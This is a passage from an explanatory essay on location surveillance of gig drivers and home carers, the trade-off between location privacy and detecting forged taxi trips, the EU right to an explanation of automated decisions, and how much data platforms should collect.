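Futurism cites a survey by the campaign group ACRE in which nearly two-thirds of deactivated drivers had fallen behind on bills and 14% faced losing their homes, though drivers in serious trouble may have been more likely to answer. Wallace (2026), in *USA*, reports that an organisation of about 20,000 app-based workers sued Uber in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that the company fails to provide the appeals process California law requires. The allegations were unproven at the time of the report.

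### Carers and the people they care for

American law requires states to use *electronic visit verification* for certain home care. The system records who provided what care, to whom, when and where, to confirm that people receive the care the state pays for. HHAeXchange, which supplies an app for it, says the app uses GPS only at the start and end of a visit.

Some systems set a *geofence*, a maximum distance from the client's home at which the carer can clock in or out. In Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*, Virginia Eubanks, who has interviewed people living with the system, says they call it an "invisible dog fence for humans". Geofencing rests on the assumption that disabled and older people stay at home. If a carer takes a client swimming and the carer's shift ends at the pool, the software treats the carer as being in the wrong place, even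 though the programme is partly meant to help clients get out.

The fence also does little to catch a carer who clocks in, goes shopping for three hours and returns to clock out. Continuous tracking would expose the absence, but it would also record every clinic, church and friend's house that an honest carer and her client visit together.

Small error rates add up here as they do for drivers. A carer with four visits a day generates eight location readings, or 2,000 in a year of 250 working days. If 1% fall outside the fence by mistake, she has 20 readings a year to explain. In Texas, a data error stops the system from verifying a visit automatically, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *Visit Maintenance* (2025), and employers can't change the GPS coordinates afterwards. This prevents them from falsifying a position, but also from correcting a wrong one.

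Critics object to the tracking even when it is accurate. Charlie Carr's *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification* points out that a system that tracks carers necessarily tracks the disabled people who employ them. California had used a web portal for a programme with 400,000 such employers, and Carr says the state had to drop it to comply with federal guidance. OnLabor's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* argues that the rules cast suspicion on low-paid women, many of them immigrants, whereas billing audits would examine the institutions. Audits could catch an agency that invents clients, but they are less useful for checking whether a carer made a particular visit.

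Some of the intrusion is avoidable. The state learns very little from checking the location of a carer who lives with the client. Washington State DSHS's *Electronic Visit Verification* sets out an exception for these carers, though agency employees must still use the system.

### What blurring a location does to detection

A platform could protect privacy by using less exact positions. In *Quantifying the Tradeoff Between Cyber-security and Location Privacy*, Suo, Renda and Zhao (2021) measured how much this would weaken a detector of forged taxi trips.

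The researchers used a year of trips by 442 taxis in Porto and, because they had no confirmed forgeries, created their own. Their hypothetical driver alters a trip to make its reward differ as much as possible from the real trip's, within three limits. He can move each position by at most c metres, he can alter at most a share q of the positions, and every position must be plausible on a map. In the mildest version, he can alter up to half the positions by up to 300 metres each. In the most aggressive, he can alter all of them by up to 700 metres each.

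For privacy, they added random noise to every position before the detector received it. The chance of a reported point z, when the real point is x, falls off exponentially with the distance d between them:

density = (ε² / 2π) · e^(−ε·d)

A smaller ε means more noise, and the average displacement is 2/ε. The noise guarantees *geo-indistinguishability*, which means that if two places are a distance D apart, no report can be more than e^(ε·D) times as likely from one as from the other. For example, with ε at 0.01 per metre, the average displacement is 200 metres. For two houses 100 metres apart, the factor is e, about 2.7, so a single report is weak evidence about which house somebody was in.

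Suo and colleagues tested two detectors. One groups similar trips into clusters and flags any trip that belongs to none. The other is a recurrent neural network that compresses and reconstructs each trip, then flags those it reconstructs poorly. They scored both on AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random forged trip as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

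Without noise, the clustering method and the network did about equally well. A small amount of noise cut the clustering method's AUC by 15% and the network's by 5%. At a noise setting of ε = 0.1, both AUCs fell below 0.65, with the network's still about 10% higher. At that level, a detector shown one forged trip and one genuine trip picks the forged one less than two times in three, which is too unreliable to justify closing an account.

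Noise probably harms clustering more because it pushes honest trips away from their neighbours, making them look like outliers. Privacy protection can therefore increase false accusations as well as missed forgeries. Suo and colleagues recommend neural networks where phones blur positions before sending them. Clustering still suits small datasets, because it matched the network on exact data with less than a tenth as many trips.

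The forgeries were simple, and a driver who knew about the noise could design better ones, so the real loss might be larger. The study also didn't test rounding, the other common way to coarsen location data. Suppose a platform records only the 1-kilometre grid square that contains each position. A false shift of 300 metres parallel to one side of the square would change the recorded square only 30% of the time, and otherwise would not show in the data.

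Newer defences need even finer data. The Wi-Fi check by Yang and colleagues relies on records from within 2.5 metres, so with noise that moves positions by 20 metres on average, it would compare readings taken too far apart.

Adding noise to a person's location can also fail to protect their privacy. If a phone reports from home every night with fresh noise averaging 200 metres, the average of 100 reports is typically about 20 metres from the house. Reusing the same false point for the same place would prevent this averaging, but anyone who once matched that point to the house would recognise every later visit.

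It also matters who adds the noise. Suo and colleagues describe a trusted outside server that holds the exact positions and gives the platform only noisy ones. Such a server could also run the fraud check before adding the noise and send the platform the result. This would avoid most of the loss in accuracy, but it would cost more, and somebody would have to protect the exact trajectories stored on the server.

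### The right to an explanation

In the EU, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. To do this well, they need to know why they were refused. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much the organisation responsible for the decision must tell them.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor risk. The agency resisted explaining the score, citing a trade secret, and the information it did send her suggested that her credit was very good.

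The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

That helps both honest applicants and cheats. Suppose a lender explains that an applicant would have got the loan if her phone had spent 20 nights a month at her stated address instead of 12. An applicant with a spare phone at a friend's flat now knows how many nights to leave it there. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%.

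Under the ruling, a lender that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant receives. National law can't automatically deny her an explanation because a trade secret is involved. But the case was about a company's commercial secret, and a court might give more weight to a secret whose disclosure would help people commit fraud.

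In many location disputes, a platform could explain the contradiction it found without revealing its thresholds. It might tell a driver that his phone reported being at the airport at 14:10, when a toll camera photographed his car 10 kilometres away. He could answer that his brother had the car. A cheat would learn that the platform checks toll cameras, but he couldn't edit their records. Checks that rely on evidence outside the driver's control are therefore the easiest to explain, while a classifier that detects unnaturally smooth braking loses value as soon as forgers know what it measures.

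The right to contest a fully automated decision also gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, but a reviewer who approves every flag in ten seconds adds very little. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and gives the worker a right to written reasons and a review. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. As in Ayyub's case, much will depend on whether the reviewer may consider the worker's own explanation.

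### How much should a platform collect?

Defenders have a good argument that more data can protect honest people. In the example of a million trips, the second check, which needed another signal, removed over 19,000 false accusations. Fraud also harms honest drivers, who wait longer when others jump the pickup queue. LAist reported on an earlier crackdown at Los Angeles airport, where Uber said a couple of dozen drivers had used false locations to get to the front.

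But the platform collects the extra signal from everyone, which in the same example means 199 honest trips for every forged one. A record of somebody's movements can reveal an illness, a religion or an affair, and it stays sensitive long after the fare dispute is over. Other organisations may find new uses for the data, as HMRC did with the Home Office's travel records. A new signal from the same phone may also be wrong in the same cases as the old one, and people would then give up privacy for very little extra accuracy.

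A platform can get much of the benefit by asking for more data only after a flag. The first check in the example flags 24,600 trips, so the platform would need further evidence on about 2.5% of trips. The phone could keep a detailed log for 30 days and upload the relevant ten minutes only if the driver disputes a flag. Its protected hardware would sign the log so that the driver can't alter it later, though false radio signals could still corrupt the log before the hardware signs it. Drivers whose phones are too old to sign a log would need another way to dispute a flag, and they are among the people most likely to be wrongly flagged.
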